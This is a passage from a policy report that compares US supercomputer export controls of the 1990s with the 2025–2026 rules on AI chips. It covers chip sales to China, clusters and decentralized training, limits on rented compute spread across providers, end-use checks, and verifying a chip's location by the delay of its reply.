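A government can also change the threshold. GAO counted seven increases between 1993 and 2002, the last of which followed a letter from an industry coalition. AI chip controls have moved in both directions. The Trump administration began requiring licences to export the H20 in April 2025, and in August it announced a plan to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. Fortune (2025) reported that the government had published no regulation for the plan by the end of the month, and that Nvidia had recorded no H20 revenue from China for the quarter.

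On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and said that Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X could go to China for a 25 per cent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Under the January 2026 rule that put this into effect, a chip within the performance limits gets case-by-case review only if the applicant meets several conditions that the Bureau of Industry and Security set out:

- The chip is already on sale in the United States, and exports will not delay any order from an American customer.
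- Making chips for China will not take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer will check its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use, and the applicant will list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

The 1996 rules had no equivalent of the volume cap, so a seller could ship any number of computers that each fell below the threshold. The cap suits a policy concerned with total compute. Because it counts sales of the same product, it also stops growing once American customers move on to newer chips. Most of the other conditions protect American supply. BIS's explanation of the rule does not analyze the military uses of an H200, although GAO had repeatedly asked for that kind of analysis for computers.

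The justification had also changed since the 1990s, when officials argued that they could no longer control the machines in question. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, used some of the same language in January 2026, saying that controls "should evolve with changes in technology", but his main argument was that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had made a similar argument, which the computer makers of 2001 would have recognised. According to the Associated Press, he argued that a ban pushes Chinese companies to build competitive chips, while sales keep them dependent on American ones.

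Records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 show how far the relaxation went. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS approved about 880,000 of them, or about a quarter. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. If every approved chip were an H200, their combined TPP would be almost 14 billion, more than a thousand times the limit on rented compute that the United States set in the same month.

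The approved chips were slow to ship, however. EconoTimes (2026) notes in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* that the records mark the approvals, which ran from December 2025 to May 2026, as "Approved, not shipped". Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026). One obstacle was that Beijing required its own import licences. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and James reports that most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. That is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which kept the presumption of refusal for shipments to Chinese companies' sites abroad.

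Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. The company also left such sales out of its forecast. American officials in the 1990s worried about what buyers would do with computers once the threshold rose, and had no experience of a buyer's government restricting imports.

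### Algorithms that need less compute

Better algorithms weaken a threshold even when no new chip appears. The threshold counts arithmetic operations, and researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer of them. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed test score halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. They used more than 200 test results for models published between 2012 and 2023.

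This adds up to a 22,000-fold saving over the whole period. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson, Jayson Lynch and colleagues tried to reproduce that figure by training small models with and without the main inventions of those years. Their experiments, together with estimates from other research, accounted for less than a hundredfold saving. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older design grows with the amount of compute. Including that, they could explain a saving of nearly 7,000-fold. The other techniques they tested depended little on scale. So part of the measured progress helped developers who already had a great deal of compute more than it would have helped a small restricted user.

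Chinese developers have greatly reduced the computing power they use to train models. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. Meta had reported 30.8 million on H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with broadly similar test scores released five months earlier. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier experiments, so the full reduction was probably less than elevenfold.

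New algorithms lower the ceiling in the 1990s framework because they let the same computers do more. The nearest precedent is the Energy Department's finding that India and Pakistan could do more with the same computers once they had test data, but getting that data was a single event, and new algorithms arrive all the time.

How much algorithmic progress matters depends on what the government wants the threshold to do. If the aim is to keep a rival behind the leading American laboratories, better algorithms help both sides, and the relevant amount of compute is whatever the leaders are using, which has been growing. Officials could then raise the threshold over time without giving up their aim. If the aim is to deny a particular ability, such as a given level of skill at hacking, officials would have to keep lowering the threshold, and no administration did that with MTOPS. The limit of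 12,000,000 TPP for rented compute equals about 758 H100s. If the compute needed for a given result kept halving every eight months, a customer renting that many chips two years from now could do a training job that takes about 6,000 today.

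## How many small computers add up to a large one

The thresholds of the 1990s applied to each computer as the seller shipped it, so a buyer could order fifty machines below the licensing level and connect them into a cluster after delivery. By the end of the decade, some clusters had more computing power than single machines that needed a licence.

### Splitting a problem

A simulation of air flowing over a wing divides the air into small cells and calculates how the pressure and speed in each cell change from one time step to the next. To run it on a cluster, engineers give each computer a block of cells. Each computer calculates its own block for one time step. The cells at the edge of a block depend on neighbouring cells held by other computers, so the computers send each other their edge values over the network before starting the next step.

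Suppose one computer takes 100 seconds per step. Fifty computers can each do their share in 2 seconds, but they must also exchange results. If the exchange takes a tenth of a second, the whole step takes 2.1 seconds and the cluster is almost 48 times as fast as one computer. If the exchange takes 8 seconds on a slower network, the step takes 10 seconds and the cluster is only 10 times as fast. Adding another fifty computers would hardly help, because the calculation would fall to 1 second but the exchange would still take 8.

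Some problems need almost no communication between computers. Computers searching for the key to a code can each try different keys and send a message only when one works, so a slow network is enough. Problems in which every calculation needs the result of the one before cannot be split at all. Deadlines also matter. McLoughlin and Fergusson note that a space launch may need answers within microseconds, while other work can wait for days. Members of the Commerce Department's technical advisory committee told GAO that battlefield applications needing rapid answers might not be practical on clusters.

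### Beowulf clusters

US military researchers were combining computers in the 1960s, but clusters became cheap only in the 1990s. In 1994 Thomas Sterling and Donald Becker, working at a NASA center in Maryland, built a machine called Beowulf by connecting 16 ordinary Intel processors with Ethernet, the standard office network, and running the free Linux operating system on them. Universities copied the design with whatever computers they could afford, and "Beowulf cluster" became the general name for a supercomputer made from shop-bought parts.

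GAO's December 2000 report pictured two such clusters. One was Grendel, at Clemson University in South Carolina, and the other was at the Jawaharlal Nehru Centre for Advanced Scientific Research in India, a country in the third tier of the export rules. Another Indian facility was advertising a design that linked workstations with commercially available network equipment. The facility was on the Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to sell to it.

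According to GAO, engineers had built clusters of readily available components that performed at up to about 70,000 MTOPS. The Commerce Department's advisory committee reported the figure in May 1999, and the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, confirmed it in February 2000. The licensing level for civilian buyers in India and China was 7,000 MTOPS in May 1999. Even after it rose to 28,000 in August 2000, the fastest of these clusters had about two and a half times that performance.

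A cluster's combined rating overstates what it could do. About twenty of the fastest mass-market processors of 2000 would add up to 70,000, but GAO warned against adding ratings because the sum leaves out the time spent distributing tasks and exchanging results. Livermore's analysts estimated that commercial clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel supercomputers. But linking the computers added only 10 to 30 per cent to their cost, and the software was widely available.

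Livermore concluded that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, agreed that people in China, India and elsewhere knew how to build clusters, but said that they were harder to operate than to build. A working laboratory has to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data between computers, disks and archives. Supercomputer makers supplied software for this, and without it the staff had to do that work by hand. Livermore's analysis suggested that the extra work would be less of a problem for India and China than for the United States, since both had plenty of skilled labour at low wages.

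The President's reports to Congress in 2000 said that foreign buyers could assemble clusters, but did not mention that these clusters could reach 70,000 MTOPS. GAO argued that including the figure would have revealed that the control system was ineffective.

### Why a better rating did not help

The advisory committee had considered three alternatives to MTOPS: counting processors, measuring power consumption and running the Linpack test. Each would have rated one machine at a time. If the rule had required a licence for any computer with eight or more processors, a buyer could have ordered many four-processor computers and connected them.

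GAO collected other proposals from government and industry experts. One was to rate a computer by the number of processors its owner might later install, but the owner could still have linked it to others. Another was to control network equipment, which would have addressed clusters directly. But factories around the world made such equipment, and the control would have worked only if all of it came from the United States or from countries bound to enforce American rules. A third was to raise the threshold to the level that clusters could reach, 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS. That would have made the rule consistent but ended control of everything below that level.

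The memory-bandwidth control that a Defense Department office was considering would have covered only specialised machines, for problems that could not run on clusters. Industry experts estimated that about 300 of these machines were sold a year. The government moved in this direction in 2006 with adjusted peak performance, a measure that a panel of government and industry experts had agreed on in 2004. GAO counts the measure as the response to one of its recommendations. GAO also recommended that the Defense Department identify the countermeasures the United States might need against military gains from unlicensed computers, including clusters, and records that the department took no action.

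### Training an AI model over slow links

AI training seems poorly suited to clusters because the chips must exchange data so often. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, each group of chips processes a different batch of text and calculates how every parameter should change. The groups average these changes, apply them, and start on the next batch with identical models. Usually, all the chips wait for each exchange to finish. When a large model is split across several chips, those chips also pass intermediate results to each other while processing each batch.

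Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the links this requires. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers in the same data center exchange tens of gigabytes. An internet connection of a few hundred megabits per second is roughly a thousand times slower than the links between servers. The research group Epoch AI worked out what that would mean in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), using DeepSeek's V3 model and a home upload speed of 60 megabits per second:

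- V3 has 671 billion parameters, and training it took about 235,000 updates.
- Sending and receiving 32 bits per parameter takes about 8 days per update.
- 235,000 updates × 8 days is about 5,000 years.

Researchers have cut this traffic by exchanging results less often and sending less each time. Google DeepMind researchers published an influential version, DiLoCo, in 2023. Methods of this kind mostly work as follows:

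1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts the old model from the new one to find how far each parameter has moved.
4. The sites compress these changes and send them to one another.
5. Every site averages the changes, applies the result to the old model and begins the next round from there.

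In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) used 30 local steps per round. Each site sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, or 1 in 64. Each change sent took 14 bits (2 for its value and 12 for its position) instead of the usual 32. Together, these measures reduced the data sent per exchange by a factor of 64 × 32 ÷ 14, or about 146. Because the sites communicated only once every 30 steps, total traffic was roughly 4,400 times lower than with a full exchange at every step. Each site added the changes it had left out to those of the next round, so small changes were delayed rather than lost.

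Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research divided the model itself among the participants. Each held only some of its layers, so home graphics cards with little memory could take part. The layers must constantly exchange data, and the researchers compressed that traffic about a hundredfold.

### The largest runs so far

The table estimates total training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), using a standard rule of six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). All four runs used computers spread across the internet.

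| Run | Reported | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 63% of a central cluster's output per unit of compute |

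Up to 20 participants at a time trained Covenant-72B, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips each. They alternated between 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communicating. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent, against 65.6 for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data center on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues say the comparison is not fully controlled, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so part of the result may come from better training data.

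Training across many sites is less efficient even without network delays, because separately trained copies of a model diverge, and averaging them gives a slightly worse result than training one model throughout. Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same result takes 1.5 times as much compute with eight sites as with one. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six.

More recent work suggests the penalty may be smaller. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on eight separate groups of chips. The results matched ordinary training with about a hundredth of the bandwidth, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. *SPICE* (2026) describes a method in which each site exchanges fewer values with more partners, which limits the loss as sites are added.

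All of these runs are small compared with those of the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet runs of 2025 used about a thousandth of the compute of xAI's Grok 4, which implies several times 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. It also estimated that the compute used in such runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for frontier models. The latest runs have grown more slowly. Covenant-72B used about eight times the compute of INTELLECT-1, some 15 months later, which is close to the frontier's growth rate.

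Epoch AI expects bandwidth to be less of an obstacle than finding enough chips. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins and was the largest of its kind, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. On that basis, Epoch AI thinks internet projects are unlikely to reach frontier scale this decade. But the estimate is about networks of volunteers and small companies. A large company that rents data center chips doesn't have to persuade thousands of people to contribute theirs.

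Large companies already train models across several data centers. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model in four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between data centers can provide. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips in two data centers some 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96 per cent of the speed it had reached in one. Companies have a strong incentive to spread training out, because the biggest clusters now need more electricity and cooling than one site can supply (Shilov, 2026, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*).

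### Renting below the limit in several places

Controls on rented compute face a version of the cluster problem. The November 2026 limit of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 758 H100s or 300 B200s. If each provider applied it only to its own machines, a customer could rent 700 H100s from each of five providers, 3,500 in total, without exceeding the limit at any of them.

| Records examined | H100s | TPP | Share of the limit |
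|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 700 | 11.1 million | 92% |
| All five providers | 3,500 | 55.4 million | 462% |

None of the five providers would see anything above the limit. If the customer used all the chips for one training run, Epoch AI's penalty for five sites would be a factor of about 1.37, so the 3,500 chips would do the work of roughly 2,550 in one place, still more than three times the limit. The November rule defines linked data centers, and its effect depends largely on which of these arrangements the definition covers.

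DeepSeek V3 gives an idea of what such a total could produce. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s with a total TPP of 32.4 million, and a third of that cluster would fall below the limit. By the same estimate, splitting the run among three sites would increase the compute needed by about a quarter, adding two weeks to a run of about 57 days. This is only a calculation, and V3 has more than nine times as many parameters as Covenant-72B, the largest of the internet runs above.

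A frontier model would be much harder to train this way, because it would take more large accounts than anyone could easily hide. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes the latest model from the Marin project, an open research effort that began at Stanford University. Only 23 billion of the model's 535 billion parameters are active for any one token. According to Huxiu's news report *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run was to use 11 racks of 72 Blackwell chips for about three months and perform 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same pace, 300 B200s would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in three months. Matching the training compute of Grok 4, assumed to be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would take 500 such rentals if splitting the work caused no loss, and more than 2,000 with Epoch AI's penalty.

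A limit on each site therefore hinders the training of frontier models much more than the training of models one or two generations behind them. It also restricts computing speed but not how long a customer can compute. A customer that used 300 B200s for a year could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the whole Marin run, without exceeding the limit.

Some AI work splits almost as easily as codebreaking. When a company runs a finished model, each user's request is a separate job, so ten rentals of 100 chips can answer about as many requests as one rental of 1,000. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, can also be partly split. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Epoch AI describes a 2025 project, INTELLECT-2, that collected attempts from more than 800 computers, and generating them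 took about four times as much compute as updating the model.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training (2025)* points out that regulators have found large data centers attractive places to apply rules because they are easy to detect and few companies own them. Dividing the work weakens both advantages. If one company rents from five providers under its own name, each provider has a record of only its own share, and someone would have to combine the five records to see the total. If five subsidiaries rent separately, even one provider serving all of them could mistake them for unrelated customers unless it knew who owned them. Pooled records would need to show each customer's ultimate parent company, the number and type of chips, and the dates of use.

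The government of the 1990s had no comparable source of information on clusters. It had no list of buyers for computers sold below the notification level, and a computer could change hands several times before someone connected it to others. Cloud providers bill for every rental, so the information exists, but it is spread across competing companies in different countries. Even a complete total would not show whether the chips were working together. A business running chatbots for customers in five countries could produce the same figures as one splitting a training run five ways, and officials would have to ask further questions to tell them apart.

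## How officials check where an exported computer is and who uses it

A licence depends on a buyer's promises about where a computer will go and what the buyer will do with it. BIS tests some of those promises by sending officials on visits it calls end-use checks. Officials make a pre-licence check while an application is open, to check whether the buyer is a genuine business. They make a post-shipment verification after delivery, to check that the buyer still has the goods and is using them as agreed.

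Officials now make almost all checks after delivery. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, and only 54 of them were pre-licence checks, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so officials decided nearly all of them without visiting the buyer.

### How a check works

Export compliance specialists at BIS choose which shipments to check. Export control officers, who work from US embassies and consulates, make most of the visits. In the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covered controls on Russia and Belarus, auditors divided the procedure into five steps:

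1. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments and proposes which to check.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government or the company, and the officer arranges the visit through the US embassy.
3. The officer goes to the shipment's final destination, looks for the goods and collects evidence.
4. The specialist records the result and recommends a rating, which a supervisor approves or changes.
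5. If the result is unsatisfactory, the specialist puts the companies involved on an internal watch list, so that officials look harder at their future licence applications.

Before the visit, the specialist tries to get the licence, shipping documents, invoice and pictures of the product from the exporter, so that the officer can check the goods on site against them. For 111 of the 157 checks the auditors reviewed, specialists had not filed such records in the case system. For seven checks, the specialists could find no documents at all, not even the officer's report.

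A check ends in one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying with the licence and the regulations. "Unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation, such as goods that had gone to someone else. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the buyer would not cooperate or had no premises at the address. Of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified.

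An unfavorable rating should lead to an investigation. After an unverified rating, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, a public list of foreign parties whose legitimacy it could not confirm. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions for sales to that company and must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence. In October 2022 BIS added a timetable for cases where a foreign government blocks the check. After 60 days without a visit, BIS starts to put the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days it starts to move the company to the much stricter Entity List.

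Specialists have used the Unverified List sparingly. Of the unverified checks in the Russia audit, none of the 29 from fiscal year 2022 led to a listing, and only 8 of the 65 from 2023 did. In one case, a company that was supposed to receive goods in Hong Kong had no premises there and did not answer a request for a check. The officer recommended listing it, but the specialist did not nominate it.

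### Exporters take over the screening

The 1996 rules left most of the work of identifying buyers to the computer companies. An exporter had to screen its customers for links to armed forces and weapons programs, and use the results to decide whether it needed a licence. For every computer above 2,000 MTOPS, it also had to record the date of shipment, the intended use, and the name and address of the end user and each intermediary. The government remained responsible for post-shipment checks.

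Export licences for computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Almost 96 per cent of high-performance computer exports in those two years were made without an individual licence, including 77 machines to China and 19 to India between January 1996 and September 1997. For these sales, the government depended on quarterly reports from exporters.

GAO examined the reports in 1998 and found them incomplete. One company named a single intermediary, although its staff said it used several. Another gave the end use of some computers as "resale" and supplied statements from its resellers instead of from the actual users. A third company's contracts required resellers to identify the final customer, so better records were possible. Some government and industry officials also thought exporters could not tell civilian from military buyers in countries such as China, because sometimes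 only the government had the necessary information.

### The 1998 act and China's refusal

Some computers exported without a licence reached buyers the rules should have kept them from, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In late 1997 Congress limited exporters' discretion by passing the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998, which made them give notice before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. If the Secretary of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The act also required the Commerce Department to make a post-shipment check on every such computer.

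That was far more than the department had been doing. GAO counted 20 checks of computers by US embassy staff in three years, plus 19 visits by special teams from Washington in 1997. China, where many of the new checks would have to take place, did not allow them. Britain, Germany and France did not let American officials make checks either, but their own officials made them and passed on the results.

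In June 1998 China reportedly agreed to terms for visits to check on high-technology exports in general. The two governments still disagreed about access to particular sites. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, critics called the visits that followed erratic and incomplete.

The House of Representatives created a select committee the same year, under Representative Christopher Cox, after allegations that two American satellite companies had passed technology to China. The Cox Committee also investigated computers, and published a declassified report in May 1999. It concluded that Chinese buyers had got around the controls and that American officials had failed to monitor or enforce them. It also found that exporters generally did not know how Chinese customers used their machines, partly because the line between private and state-owned companies was unclear. Some buyers were linking less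 powerful computers into clusters. China's resistance to visits had kept the United States from verifying where computers were and how their owners used them.

The committee wanted a law that would require open verification in China and, if China did not cooperate, lower thresholds and licence refusals. The Clinton administration agreed that American officials needed to be able to visit licensed computers and observe their use, but said that no country would accept unannounced inspections. It also said that visiting every site, regardless of the buyer's business or how often officials had already been there, would be ineffective and wasteful.

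Later events supported the administration's objection to visiting every computer. In January 2002 Michael Garcia, the assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement, testified that officials were about 700 inspections behind. Some of the overdue visits were to computers no longer powerful enough to be controlled. Congress had let the level for mandatory checks rise with the notification level in 1999, but officials still had to make the checks required under the old level. Garcia also testified that Chinese authorities had refused access to advanced computers with potential military uses. The House voted 217 to 207 in May 2003 to keep the mandatory checks.

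### Checks since 2020

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives a count of recent post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong. The last column of the table shows the number of exports per check.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks | Exports per check |
|---|---|---|---|
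| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |

Officials made 642 checks on goods of all kinds over the five years, fewer than the backlog of about 700 in 2002. The ratios make coverage look worse than it was, because most exports are ordinary goods that officials have little reason to inspect. The number of checks nearly quadrupled in fiscal year 2023, which began the month BIS set its 60-day timetable for refusals. China was also lifting its pandemic restrictions that winter, so the timetable may not account for the whole increase.

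The auditors found that BIS had left 99 of the 642 checks open in its case system. Officers had never made 23 of those visits. Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but specialists had not submitted the results for approval. BIS guidance gives them ten days to submit a favorable result and five for an unsatisfactory one, yet half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, specialists left Chinese companies off the watch list after 13 unsatisfactory checks. BIS managers learned of the problem from the audit, because the case system doesn't send reminders. They accepted the auditors' recommendations.

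Choosing which shipments to check is also difficult. The specialists in the Russia audit searched millions of records by hand, and a senior official compared the task to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked at shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made more than 1,440 checks worldwide in fiscal year 2024 and 1,840 the next year. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) lists 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025. Officers posted abroad made about 88 per cent of the 2025 checks, which would be around 135 each for a staff of 12. They worked from Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Ottawa, Helsinki and Taipei. In November 2026 BIS named five countries with a higher than normal risk of chip diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand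 and Brazil. Of these, only Singapore had an officer in 2025. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) asked Congress for enough money to increase enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65.

BIS's totals do not separate AI servers from other goods. According to the Associated Press, US and Singaporean officials jointly inspected the premises of Megaspeed, a cloud company under investigation for alleged smuggling, in 2025, but Singapore's prime minister later said that the company's Nvidia chips had never entered Singapore. More information may come from the annual reports that a 2025 law requires BIS to send Congress on end-use checks and on licence applications involving listed companies (Akin, *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, 2025).

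### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

An officer's visit establishes where a server is on one day, and the owner can move it the next. Several proposals would have the chip itself prove its location over the internet, as often as anyone cares to ask. They rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. The test works like this:

1. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number.
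2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server confirms that the signature belongs to that chip and measures how long the reply took.
4. The time sets a maximum distance between the server and the chip.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to go both ways, so each millisecond of round-trip time means at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply from a chip after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 38 milliseconds to reply over fibre. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would allow for a faster link, but even then the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds.

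The random number stops a smuggler from preparing the reply in advance, and the signature stops a different chip from answering. Relaying the message through another computer only adds time. The method is therefore hard to cheat unless someone extracts the secret key from the chip.

A quick reply to a server's signal proves that a chip is near that server, but a slow reply may only mean that the network is busy or the cables take a roundabout route. The area within 300 kilometres of Singapore also includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. Inspectors need servers in several places to narrow down a chip's location, and near a border they may still be unable to tell which country it is in.

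The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location verification on advanced chips before export. Licensed exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip had moved to an unauthorised place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The bill as introduced did not specify a verification technique.

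On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting AI chips) outside the United States will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software assesses location from server data and communication delays. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data center chips. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers itself.

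Nvidia launched Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as an optional service to help data center operators find overheating or failing chips. The operator installs a program on each server, which sends readings on power, temperature and performance to Nvidia's cloud service. The program can also verify a chip's identity using certificates stored on the device. The identity check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to daily.dev, a news site for programmers. It would therefore not cover older chips such as the H100 and H200, which smugglers can also sell.

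TechSpot noted when the software appeared that the operator also manages it. An operator that wanted to divert chips could switch the software off or move the chips to a site without it. Nvidia would see that the chips had stopped reporting but would have to find out why, and its main sanction would be to stop selling to the customer. The new requirement could still have considerable effect, because a neocloud needs a steady supply of chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells servers in Malaysia, said the company would adopt the software if that helped its customers get approval. He also complained that customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance.

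### A box in a room

Visits and signal timing both show where a computer is. In 1998 US officials agreed with GAO that their checks established only that a machine was physically present. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that it is easy to conceal how a computer is being used, and that the officials who made the visits had no special training in computers. A visiting officer can read the serial number on a cabinet and see that the machine is running, but can't see who is logged in or what programs they are running.

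GAO reported that officials could learn more by examining a computer's internal data, but that this would be costly and intrusive and would require experts. Under some licences, the buyer might have to restrict access to the machine, let inspectors read its logs and outputs, or accept short-notice visits and remote electronic monitoring. Commerce officials told GAO that they might have reviewed logs in the past but no longer did. They had never made a short-notice visit and did no remote monitoring. They regarded supervising these conditions as the exporter's job.

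When a buyer keeps a computer and uses it itself, location is still useful evidence. A machine in a university's computer room probably serves the university, and a machine missing from that room is a strong sign of diversion. Location is much weaker evidence when the computer is rented out. An officer who visited the Indonesian data center where INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up, rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips could find all of them at the address on the paperwork and rate the check favorable. Signal timing would confirm their location. If the chips were B200s, their combined TPP would be about 92 million, nearly eight times the limit on rented compute that BIS set in November 2026.

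### What a check on a rental would have to examine

A rental check would need different evidence.

| What officials need to know | For a computer that the buyer keeps | For a rented computer |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | The buyer's name and premises | The rental contract, and the customer's owners up to its ultimate parent |
| How much compute it has | The number and type of machines on site | The chips assigned to the customer and its affiliates, at every site |
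| Who uses it | Staff at the site | Account holders, login records and anyone to whom the customer resells access |
| What they use it for | The buyer's business and licence conditions | Records of which chips worked together, for how long and on what kind of job |
| What period the evidence covers | The day of the visit | The whole rental |

Officials would first have trouble finding the rental. Specialists now choose targets from shipping and licensing records, which identify the company that imported the chips but not customers who rent them later. Officials would need customer lists from the providers, or would have to pick providers and ask them.

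The November 2026 rule requires data centers to investigate whether anyone in a Country Group D:5 country or Macau owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. An inspector could test how well a provider did this by tracing the owners of a sample of accounts through company registers. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. To check a claimed exemption, the inspector would need evidence of the customer's work as well as its name.

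Moving a few hundred servers takes trucks and several days, but a cloud provider can reassign the same chips to another customer in minutes. An inspector who looked only at current accounts would miss a three-month training run that ended the previous week. Providers would therefore have to keep records of past rentals, and officials would need the authority to request them.

Most of this evidence would come from the provider, which earns money from the customer and might face penalties itself. A false customer record is also easier to produce than a room full of servers. Officials would therefore need something to compare the records with. Suppose a provider with 3,000 chips reports that it rented 1,000 to a Chinese-owned company and left the other 2,000 idle. If power readings show all 3,000 running at full load for two months, the provider would have to explain the difference. Fleet Intelligence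 already collects readings of this kind, although Nvidia has offered it to BIS auditors only for verifying the identity and location of chips.

This comparison would not work if the provider falsely attributed the 2,000 chips to a permitted customer. The inspector would then have to trace the payments, check where the logins came from, or ask the supposed customer what it had been running.

Inspectors could do much of the work remotely using the providers' billing records, whereas in 1998 they would have had to get information about a computer's use from its owner. But the billing records belong to companies in other countries, whose governments may object to handing them over, as some objected to visits in the 1990s. Under an arrangement like the one with Britain, Germany and France, officials in Malaysia or Japan could examine a provider's records themselves and send the United States only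 the result.

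## When using a computer from abroad counts as an export

Providers and foreign governments have little reason to open rental records to US officials unless export law covers the rental. US officials have changed their position on whether it does. In the mid-1980s they tried to control who used a supercomputer as well as who owned one. In 2009 BIS decided that letting a foreign customer use a computer was generally not an export.

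### The "no access" clause

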